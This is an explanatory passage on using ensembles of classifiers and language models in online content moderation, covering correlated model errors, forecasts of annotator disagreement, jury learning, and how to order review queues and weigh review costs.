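Researchers polled models of different communities before MoMoE. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and Eric Gilbert trained a separate classifier for each of 100 Reddit communities to predict whether that community's moderators would remove a given comment. A comment's agreement score was the number of classifiers that predicted removal. A high score was meant to identify violations of "macro norms", which almost all of the communities share, such as norms against slurs and personal attacks.

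Chandrasekharan and other colleagues turned this cross-community approach into a moderation tool, described in *Crossmod* (2019). They interviewed 11 moderators from 10 communities about the limits of their tools, then built a system that makes recommendations using an ensemble of classifiers trained on past moderator decisions. In a controlled test that simulated live conversations from two communities with over 10 million subscribers each, four moderators reviewed comments that Crossmod had scored. Crossmod was 86% accurate at detecting comments they would remove. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, although 98.3% of those comments were still online. According to a University of Illinois page for a talk by its developer, Crossmod later ran in a community of more than 14 million members.

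These figures suggest that Crossmod found many violations that the communities' moderators had missed. But only four people judged the comments, and they did so in a study. Moderators may tell researchers that a rude comment should be removed, but leave it up when they are busy.

Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) later checked such counts against a human reader's judgment in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They trained 97 community classifiers in a similar way, and one of the researchers then read 1,000 comments and recorded whether each broke at least one of eight macro norms.

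| Classifiers voting to remove, out of 97 | Comments read | Share breaking a macro norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 80 | 400 | 1% |
| 80 to 84 | 200 | 9.5% |
| 85 to 89 | 200 | 12% |
| 90 or more | 200 | 28% |

Of the comments that at least 90 of the 97 classifiers voted to remove, 28% broke a shared norm, though a moderator might assume from the votes that more than 90% did. The other 72% were not necessarily all errors, because some may have broken local rules, which the classifiers had learned from but the researcher did not count. The vote count still ranked comments well and worked for the study's purpose of deciding which ones people should read, but it needed to be accompanied by a table like this one.

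The 28% also seems hard to reconcile with the 95.3% of flagged comments that Crossmod's moderators would have removed. The two studies used different comments and different questions, one about a moderator's own decision and the other about a fixed list of norms. A platform that shows moderators a vote count has to choose which of these questions the count will answer.

### Why nine votes can be worth two

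Another reason not to read a vote count as a probability is that models make many of the same mistakes. Suppose five classifiers are each right on 80% of posts. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time, and a unanimous vote is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If they always fail on the same posts, the majority is right 80% of the time and a unanimous vote is wrong 20% of the time, but the moderator sees the same "5 of 5" as when the errors are independent.

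The correlation between two models' errors, r, captures the difference. It is 0 when errors by one model are no more common on posts that the other gets wrong, and 1 when both fail on exactly the same posts. For n models with the same correlation between every pair, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from how averaging reduces random error. If each model's error has variance v, the average of m independent errors has variance v/m, and the average of n errors with pairwise correlation r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent votes. Adding more models hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

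*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 annotators. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, the 97 Reddit classifiers would be equivalent to about 2.5.

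All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculated that this figure would have been about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Agreement was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared, though disagreement was still a useful warning. In a moderation queue, a split among models is a reasonable ground for escalating a post, but a unanimous vote is not enough to exempt one from spot checks.

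The obvious remedies did little. Weighting the more accurate models more heavily, or using a standard method for estimating each model's error rate, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing models from different developers didn't remove the problem either, since the models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. On two of the three sets of language questions, the best single model clearly beat the panel.

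Kohli's task was not moderation, several of the nine models are now old, and some of the answers counted as errors were on sentences that the annotators disagreed about. But other studies have also found that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different companies shared confident errors on difficult science and mathematics questions more often than chance would explain.

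Using better models may not prevent shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. In one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between the two.

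In moderation, new slang is a likely source of shared errors. Five classifiers trained before an emoji acquired its drug meaning may all classify a dealer's post as acceptable. The card would then show high consensus on a post that needs review by someone who knows the emoji's new meaning.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Many platforms would use two models rather than nine, with one checking the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often such a check fails because both models are wrong. In moderation terms, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmless posts that each model wrongly calls violations. The share that both get wrong is

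p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the first model is wrong on 10% of harmless posts and the second on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of these posts. If the second model is wrong only where the first is, both are wrong on 5%. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%. Comparing the two models would then miss half of the second model's errors, because the first model gives the same wrong answer on those posts.

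Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on factual claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the same activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from different families, so a platform choosing a second model should not give up much accuracy for variety.

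A platform can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It asks each model, separately, whether the post breaks the rule and whether it complies with the rule. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, and if two models do so on the same post, they share an error. In the tests on factual claims, this kind of check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It cannot catch errors when both models are consistently wrong, because their answers look the same as those of two models that are right. It also assumes that a post either breaks the rule or complies with it, which may not hold when a rule is vague.

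### When agents also give their reasons

A split vote does not show why the models disagree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to learn more from split votes with a method called Reasoning Trace Divergence Analysis. They ran one language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, as five agents, each prompted to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification.

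The system then converted each of the five justifications into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average similarity across all ten pairs. It counted the agents as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same decision, and their reasons as similar if the average similarity was 0.72 or more. These two tests put each post into one of four states.

Wawer and Chudziak tested the method on 1,000 English posts from a public collection of hate speech ratings that keeps each annotator's answer. They measured human disagreement by the spread of the annotators' ratings of a post, on a scale from 0 to 1.

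| Agents' decisions | Agents' reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split 3–2 | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split 3–2 | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

The aim was to find the quarter of posts on which annotators disagreed most, and the method ranked those posts above the rest with an AUC of 0.72. Vote entropy, which measures only how evenly the agents' votes divide, had an AUC of 0.66, and a single agent's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.61. The method also outperformed simpler measures when Wawer and Chudziak replaced the model with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3.

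This gain is real but modest, and it required some human labels. The researchers chose the 0.72 similarity cutoff using annotators' disagreement on 200 other posts. A conventional classifier trained on a separate 200 posts did about as well as the new method, with an AUC of 0.73. Most of the information seems to come from whether the agents' votes agree. Average human disagreement was about 0.38 on posts where the agents agreed and 0.74 where they split. Among the split posts, it was 0.81 when the agents gave similar reasons, only somewhat higher than the 0.73 when they did not.

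The agents split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 posts, whereas five coin tosses would split that way only 62.5% of the time. This is probably because the prompts pull the agents in fixed directions, with the harm agent tending to remove posts and the free-expression agent tending to keep them. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents the same prompt, the method lost its advantage. The disagreement is therefore partly a product of the design, and a platform that escalated every three-to-two split would send moderators three-quarters of these posts. Escalating only the splits in which the agents gave similar reasons would send them 127 posts, closer to a realistic review capacity. The proportions would differ in live traffic because the researchers deliberately selected a varied sample.

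Annotators disagreed more about the 41 posts on which agents agreed for similar reasons than about those on which agents agreed for different reasons (0.59 versus 0.34). This is surprising because Wawer and Chudziak describe agreement for similar reasons as a candidate for automated decisions, since the agents seem to understand the post in the same way and reach the same conclusion. A platform that automated decisions on the first group and sent the second to moderators would be automating the posts that annotators disagreed about more.

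One possible explanation is that all five agents are the same underlying model. When they give similar reasons, they may all be making the same mistake, whereas a conclusion they reach through five different arguments may be more reliable. The pattern could also be due to chance, since 41 posts is a small sample. Another of the paper's results makes it harder to interpret. Across all 1,000 posts, human disagreement tended to be higher when the agents' reasons were less similar (a correlation of 0.38). But in the table, average disagreement is higher for posts with similar reasons (about 0.76) than for the rest (about 0.64). Both can be true if the relationship is not linear, but a platform should repeat the test on its own posts before relying on any of the four states.

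Wawer and Chudziak are unsure what the splits mean. They call similar reasons with opposite decisions "the signature of irreducible value pluralism", meaning that the agents understand the post alike but rank values such as safety and free speech differently. Elsewhere they are more cautious, writing that a split shows that the decision depends on which prompt the model received, not that people's values conflict. The model may have written its justifications to fit a decision, and similar wording does not prove that it reached its answers in similar ways. Annotators may disagree because a post is unclear or because some of them were careless.

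In their own example, a post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were "destroying everything we built". The harm and community-norms agents voted to remove it, the free-expression and legal agents voted to keep it, and annotators were deeply divided, with a disagreement of 0.82. The split could reflect a conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech, or it could reflect missing context, since nobody in the test could see who "these people" were. A moderator who opened the thread might find that the phrase referred to an ethnic minority or to the board of a football club.

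## Predicting how much people will disagree

Disagreement among models is only an indirect sign of whether people will disagree about a post. A platform can instead ask several people to label each post in a large set, then train a model to predict how divided people will be about a new post. A moderator might then see a forecast such as "about four in ten people would keep this post".

### What a majority label leaves out

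A majority label is the same whether the vote is 5 to 0 to remove a death threat or 3 to 2 to remove the bombing survivor's bitter joke. Divided votes are common. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports some form of disagreement on 85% of comments, though that figure includes disagreement about whether people would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

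People can disagree about a post that the classifier labels correctly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post that 60% of annotators label one way and 40% the other. A classifier that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error on that post, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree.

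The drug emoji is the opposite case, because the classifier gets the dealer's post wrong but anyone who knows the emoji's new meaning would agree about the post. One well-informed moderator can correct that mistake, whereas a second moderator's opinion would be more useful on the survivor's joke. A platform therefore needs separate estimates of how likely the classifier is to be wrong and how likely people are to disagree.

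### A score for disagreement

Let p be the share of people who would remove a post. If two people judge it independently, the chance that the first removes it and the second keeps it is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the probability that they disagree is

2p(1 − p).

For a 90/10 split, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. For a 60/40 split, it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.50 for an even split. Two people would disagree about a post with a 60/40 split almost half the time, even though "a 60% majority" may sound like a clear preference. The score is the same whether 90% would remove the post or 90% would keep it, so it measures how divided people are but not which way they lean.

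Small panels measure disagreement poorly. If 10% of people would keep a post, five randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 59% of the time; if 40% would keep it, about 9% of the time. Small panels also understate disagreement on average. A 3 to 2 vote gives a disagreement score of 0.48, but six of the ten pairs of annotators disagree, a rate of 0.60. Multiplying the score by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of annotators, corrects for this. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per item, which would more than double the cost of using five.

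### Predicting disagreement from the text

A developer could train a classifier to predict p and put its output into the formula. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, instead trained models to predict the disagreement itself. They proved that this is better when the labelers know things that the model cannot see. Their labelers were doctors who graded eye photographs for diabetic damage and could also know a patient's medical history.

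The same argument applies to "See you after school", an invented example in which the model receives only that message, while the annotators read the whole conversation. The two kinds of conversation are equally common.

| Earlier messages | Share who would remove it | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Plans to walk home | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.18 |

A classifier that sees only the message can at best predict the average share, 0.50, which gives a disagreement score of 0.50. A model trained directly on the disagreement scores would predict 0.18, which is correct in both cases. The classifier's score is too high because 2p(1 − p) curves downwards, so the score of the average share is never lower than the average of the scores. The excess is twice the variance of p across the hidden conversations, here 2 × 0.16 = 0.32.

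A platform relying on the classifier's figure might send this message to several moderators when one moderator with the full conversation could settle it. But the message still needs review despite the low score of 0.18, because the classifier cannot determine which conversation the message belongs to.

Direct prediction achieved an AUC of 78.1% for finding eye photographs that divided doctors, compared with 76.6% for the better of two classifier-based methods. That gain is small, and the study did not test moderation. The proof also assumes that annotators have information the model lacks. If they label isolated comments, they have no more information than the model, and some of their disagreement will be about context that a moderator could look up.

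### Predicting each annotator's label

Another method is to predict how each annotator would label a post and then count the predicted votes. This shows which annotators are likely to disagree as well as how many. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) describes a model by Davani and colleagues that predicted every annotator's judgment and was at least as accurate on the majority label as models trained on majority votes.

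Shahriar and Solorio (2023), in *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, compared the two approaches on tweets about Brexit that the same six annotators had labelled for hate speech. Predicting the vote shares directly gave an error of 0.309, while predicting each annotator's label separately and averaging the results reduced it to 0.169. On Arabic posts that three annotators had labelled for misogyny and sexism, the error fell from 0.575 to 0.268. These gains may be overstated. The error formula printed in the paper rewards high predicted shares and doesn't penalise ones that are too high, so if the researchers used it as printed, a model could improve its score by overestimating the shares.

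The method also needs the same annotators to label the whole dataset. Shahriar and Solorio could not use it on a third dataset, because the five people who labelled each tweet came from a pool of 819 and changed from tweet to tweet.

### Choosing whose judgments count

Jury learning solves this problem by borrowing from recommender systems, which predict what one person will think of a film partly from the ratings of similar people. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and also gave details such as their race, gender and politics. The model learns from the comment's text, the groups an annotator belongs to, and that annotator's own ratings.

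The user chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, with four of the twelve seats reserved for Black jurors. The system fills each seat with a randomly chosen annotator who fits it, predicts each one's rating of the new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up, then reports the median result and how often the juries reached different verdicts. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

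"8 of 12 jurors say toxic" is a prediction of how the jurors would have voted on a new comment that none of them has read. A moderator could easily mistake it for a real vote.

On new comments, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everybody. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals rather than demographics. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (an error of 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while jury learning was about equally accurate for both (0.65 and 0.62). An error of 0.61 is still large when a rating of 1 is enough to count a comment as toxic. Averaging over panels of ten reduced the error to 0.27.

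Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, nearly all of whom worked on Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable responses, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors as the original annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of classifications. The researchers did not test whether the new classifications were better, and the moderators did not use the juries' verdicts to decide live cases.

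### Testing classifiers against individuals

When people disagree, no single label can satisfy all of them, and testing a classifier against majority labels hides this. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead tested classifiers against individual annotators' opinions, after accounting for how people sometimes contradict themselves.

Some annotators had labelled the same comment twice. Let f be the chance that a label differs from the one that the annotator would usually give that comment. An annotator's two labels differ when exactly one of them is unusual, so the rate of self-contradiction is r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

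f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f, the chance that a vote differs from the annotator's usual label, was about 0.176. If p is the observed vote share and p* is the share based on everyone's usual label, then p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f, and therefore p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f). This correction changes a 60/40 split to roughly 65/35 and lowers the disagreement score only from 0.48 to about 0.45, so most of the disagreement remains.

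A real toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual labels corrected for inconsistency. The drop comes from counting annotators who disagreed with the majority, not from the correction. A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label would score 1.0 against majority labels, 0.697 against the raw individual labels, and 0.734 against the corrected ones. It would also catch only 49.4% of individual "toxic" judgments, because the rest were about comments that most annotators found acceptable.

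On 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, the correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary labels and accuracy on annotators' most frequent labels.

### Careless labels, unclear rules and missing context

A model trained on annotator disagreement may learn to predict bad labelling. Villate-Castillo and colleagues list careless annotation, ambiguity and missing information as causes of disagreement that are hard to tell apart from real differences of opinion. If annotators were tired or could not see the thread, a moderator might get a warning about a clash of values that does not exist.

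Better annotation can partly separate these causes. Asking annotators the same question twice measures carelessness and indecision. Showing the thread to half of the annotators would reveal how much disagreement comes from missing context. Rewriting the guidelines tests whether the rule was the problem. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this on a political science task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, and agreement among three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But those three people were the researchers, who had already labelled the same texts and written the new guidelines, so practice may explain some of the gain.

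Clearer guidelines may do less to reduce disagreement about hate speech. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that low agreement on German hate speech is common even with detailed guidelines.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical method that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. The method recovered the correct answers better than traditional ones did, but on synthetic data, where the researchers knew those answers. In real data, a careful annotator whose view is unusual within their group may look much like a careless one.

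### Can language models predict disagreement?

Ni and colleagues gave language models the annotators' guidelines and asked what percentage of people would apply a label. On posts from the social network Gab, the best model's predictions of annotator disagreement correlated with actual disagreement at 0.46. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55. The language models did fairly well without that training, but both results leave most of the variation in disagreement unexplained.

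In 95% of comparisons, asking a model for a percentage predicted how much people would disagree better than running the same prompt ten times and counting the answers. A model may give the same answer all ten times about a post that divides people.

On highly disputed posts, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of 40 posts, their reasoning usually assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. Even the most accurate language model on disputed Gab posts did no better than answering "50%" every time. Its average error was 17.0 percentage points, while the constant answer would have been off by at most 17, because the minority share on disputed posts was always between a third and a half.

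Those models date from early 2025 or before. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts from 14 political science studies. They scored the models' disagreement on each text by applying 2p(1 − p) to the models' votes. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average score was 0.075 on texts where three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. The other seven studies showed a similar difference. Disagreement among a varied set of models can therefore help identify texts that divide people, although none of these tasks was moderation.

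*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) measured how difficult moderation dilemmas were rather than how much people disagreed about them. Each of 1,854 US adults saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same type of slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer to choose and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning.

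For single decisions, the correlation between people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning was 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs. Reasoning length may therefore help a platform find kinds of posts that are hard to judge, but it only weakly predicts how long a person will need for a particular post.

Models and people also made different choices more often on the harder pairs. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned least, it matched the person's choice 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth where it reasoned most, it matched 51% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one person judged each pair, so we cannot tell from the study whether people would have disagreed with one another. Response times do not settle this, because people may take a long time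 and still agree, or answer at once and disagree. The participants were also not moderators, who usually judge one post at a time rather than comparing two.

### Whose disagreement the forecast represents

A forecast of disagreement describes the people who supplied the labels, and they may differ from the people a post affects. For example, every member of a small religious group might recognise a coded insult as hateful while nobody else does. If 5% of annotators belong to the group, p is 0.05 and the disagreement score is only 0.095. A panel of five annotators will include no member of the group 77% of the time, so the post will usually seem to cause no disagreement even though everyone it targets objects to it.

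The Brexit tweets had a different kind of panel, made up of three Muslim immigrants to the UK and a control group of three people. If the two groups gave opposite answers about a tweet, its disagreement score would be 0.50, the maximum. The same tweet can therefore look undisputed or evenly split depending on who labels it.

Jury learning lets a platform give the affected group more jury seats, but someone still has to decide which group that is and how many seats it gets. The dataset must also include enough annotators from that group. The test data for jury learning had only 54 annotators who were Hispanic, male and conservative, and a dataset may have no annotators from a small forum.

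Moderators also differ from the annotators in *Jury Learning*, who rated how toxic they found a comment, because a moderator decides whether it breaks a written rule. Moderators with the same training may agree about a comment that divides the public. But the 2021 study by Gordon and colleagues cites research in which moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed with each other about 29% of removed posts.

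A moderator can use a forecast based on the public's labels to anticipate when users may object to a decision. To predict whether a colleague would decide differently, a platform needs past cases that several of its own moderators judged independently. The platform should state on screen which group the forecast describes, for example "members of the public often disagree about posts like this" or "moderators here often disagree about posts like this".

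## Turning scores into low-confidence flags and review queues

Once a classifier has scored the posts, the platform has to decide which posts its moderators will see, in what order, and which posts get a low-confidence flag. It can use the same score for the review queue and the flags, but the best order for the queue depends on what happens to the posts that nobody reviews.

### Ranking by toxicity or by uncertainty

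A common way to order a queue is by p, the classifier's estimate of the chance that a post breaks a rule. Uncertainty ranking orders it by p(1 − p) instead, which is highest when p is 0.50. This formula is half the disagreement score for people, in which p is a share of annotators.

| Post | p | p(1 − p) | Place by toxicity | Place by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death threat | 0.97 | 0.029 | 1 | 3 (tied) |
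| "Fresh snow, message me" | 0.62 | 0.236 | 2 | 2 |
| Bitter joke about an attack | 0.45 | 0.248 | 3 | 1 |
| Birthday greeting | 0.03 | 0.029 | 4 | 3 (tied) |

A moderator with time for two posts would see the threat and the snow post under the first order, and the joke and the snow post under the second, which ranks by uncertainty. The second order is better if the classifier removes the threat by itself, because a moderator would only confirm that decision. If every removal needs a moderator's approval, the second order leaves the threat online.

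In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues compared the two orders in a benchmark from Google and its unit Jigsaw. They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, about 10% of them toxic, and tested them on more Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from about 50 news sites, about 2.5% of them toxic. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, with five methods of estimating uncertainty. Each classifier could send between 0.1% and 20% of comments to a simulated moderator who was always right.

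Ranking by uncertainty gave the combined system a higher AUC at every review capacity tested. On the Wikipedia comments, reordering the queue improved the AUC more than any change to the model did. Review efficiency, which the study defines as the share of reviewed comments the model had misclassified, rose by more than 30 percentage points.

The advantage did not hold on every measure. On the news comments, with standard training, toxicity ranking found errors more efficiently once moderators could review about 2% of comments. On Wikipedia, it gave higher overall accuracy when they could review more than 10%. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest this is because the classifiers wrongly flagged more comments than they missed, so a moderator working down from the most toxic scores eventually reaches most of the errors. A platform with a large review capacity should therefore test both rankings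 on its own posts.

These results are five years old, and newer models differ widely in how well low confidence predicts their errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested open language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. If people reviewed the half of the items on which the model was least confident, the error rate on the other half would be 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 13.6% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B, it would be 24.7%, compared with about 32%.

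OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, yet it gained the least from review. It missed 54% of harmful items, many of them with high confidence. Temperature scaling cut the models' calibration errors to between a sixth and about a third of their original size, but neither it nor Platt scaling changed the order of the queue.

Models can also be confident in the errors that people would most object to. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a model chose a rating that none of a post's annotators had chosen. The two larger models they tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more confident in these cases than the two smaller ones. A low-confidence flag would tend to miss such posts.

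### What a moderator adds to accuracy

Kivlichan and colleagues derive a simple identity for the accuracy of the combined system:

team accuracy = model accuracy + review capacity × review efficiency.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of posts, moderators can review 10% of them, and the classifier is wrong on half of the posts they review. If the moderators correct all the errors they see, they fix half of the classifier's errors and raise team accuracy to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

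The identity assumes that moderators correct every error they see and never overturn a right label. Without that assumption, let h be the moderators' accuracy on the reviewed posts and a the classifier's accuracy on the same posts. Nothing changes on the other posts, so

team accuracy = model accuracy + review capacity × (h − a).

If moderators are right on 80% of the reviewed posts, team accuracy is 0.90 + 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.93. If a worse queue sends them posts on which the classifier is right 85% of the time, team accuracy falls to 0.895, and the platform would do better without the review. A moderator who accepts every label has the same accuracy as the classifier, so h − a is zero and the review adds nothing. Here h is moderators' accuracy on the posts in the queue, which may be well below their usual accuracy because those posts are harder.

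The same correction changes an older rule for when to stop reviewing. Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, proposed that people review the most uncertain posts first and stop when accuracy is furthest above what reviewing the same number of random posts would achieve. At that point, the classifier is about as likely to be wrong on the next post as on an average post. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, their best classifier was right on 94.1%. Reviewing 23.9% of the comments raised this to 99.4%, again assuming that the reviewer was always right.

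Those figures imply that the classifier was already right on about 78% of the reviewed comments. Moderators with 90% accuracy would therefore raise the total only to about 97%, and moderators with 78% accuracy would not raise it at all. The stopping point would also be too late for the moderators with 90% accuracy, because near the end of the queue they would be checking labels with about a 6% chance of being wrong while making mistakes on 10% of posts.

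### When a review is worth its cost

Accuracy counts every error equally and treats a moderator's time as free. To include both costs, let C be the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a review. If the platform accepts the classifier's label, the expected cost is (1 − a)C. If a moderator reviews the post, it is R + (1 − h)C. Here a and h are the chances that the classifier and the moderator are right about this particular post. Review is cheaper when

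(h − a) × C > R.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $2 and a review costs $0.20. The classifier's label on the snow post has a 0.62 chance of being right. A moderator with a 0.90 chance of being right would save an expected 0.28 × $2 = $0.56, so the review is worthwhile. A moderator who does not know the slang and has only a 0.70 chance would save an expected $0.16, less than the review costs.

When moderators don't have time for every worthwhile review, the platform can rank posts by expected saving per minute of review. A 30-second review that saves $0.60 is worth more per minute than a five-minute video review that saves $2.

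Missed violations and wrongful removals often have different costs. Suppose a missed violation costs $4, a wrongful removal $1 and a review $0.40, and the moderator is always right. If p is the probability that a post is a violation, leaving it up has an expected cost of $4 × p, and removing it costs $1 × (1 − p). Both choices cost $0.80 at p = 0.20, where review saves the most, so a post with that score should be first in the queue. Removing a post at p = 0.50 costs only $0.50. Review costs less than either automatic choice between p = 0.10 and p = 0.60, so the system would remove the snow post at 0.62 without review. Ranking posts by p(1 − p) minimizes cost only if both errors cost the same.

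*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) used a cost model of this kind to test whether one score can find both costly errors and posts that divide people. It tested one of the new "System One" models on 142,658 news comments, many of them disputed. The model's confidence was the better guide to which posts to escalate to reduce costs, but it did no better than chance at finding the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most (an AUC of 0.46). In one example, the model gave a sarcastic insult a 0.96 chance of being toxic, while 59% of annotators called it toxic.

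Yadav found the disputed comments more reliably by using the model to assess six narrower categories, such as threats, insults and obscenity, and measuring its uncertainty about each, which raised the AUC to 0.75. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the AUC rose much less, from 0.562 to 0.607, and the method did worse than ordinary confidence for Perspective and two other specialist classifiers.

A platform may therefore need two queues, one for posts that a single moderator can review and one for disputed posts that may need several. The cost rule gives disputed posts low priority in the first queue because, when informed people are split, one more opinion is unlikely to improve on the classifier's label.

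### Predicting errors and giving a reason

A platform can also train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues did this for language models that moderate text and video. Several of the researchers work at Zefr, which checks whether content is suitable for advertisers.

The language model answers a moderation question with one of four numbers: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive evidence and 3 for an inconclusive definition. The second model, a simple linear one, then estimates the chance that the answer is right from three groups of features:

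- the probabilities of the possible answers, including the gap between the top two and how widely the probability is spread
- the confidence that the language model states, as a percentage and as a band from "very low" to "very high"
- whether the language model chose answer 2 or 3.

The researchers left out features from step-by-step reasoning because reasoning made the models more confident and their calibration worse.

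Answers 2 and 3 give a reason for the uncertainty. Cases with missing evidence, such as a video without a transcript or with unclear images, go to senior reviewers, who can supply that evidence only if their screen shows more than the model received. Cases that the policy does not clearly cover prompt the platform to update its guidelines or retrain the model. No answer covers posts on which informed people would disagree. The study measured whether answers 2 and 3 helped to predict errors, but not whether the reasons were correct. Fewer than 5% of cases received either answer.

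On 1,680 English texts, the method predicted GPT-4o-mini's errors with an AUC of 93.5%, compared with 83.6% for the best single measure. For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUC rose only from 91.1% to 91.7%. Results were mixed on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and the AUC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 75.2% to 68.3%. The test sets contained a higher share of errors than live traffic would, because the researchers removed many of the cases the models had answered correctly.

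### An error in the published savings

Bachar and colleagues report that on the texts their method reduced GPT-4o-mini's expected cost to $38, from $132 with the best simpler method and $127 with no review at all. Their cost formula does not support this. With m for the cost of an error and r for the cost of a review, it is

m × missed errors + (r − m) × caught errors + r × needless reviews.

A caught error already lowers the cost by not appearing among the missed errors. Subtracting m again counts the same saving twice. With a moderator who is always right, the total should be

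m × missed errors + r × all reviews.

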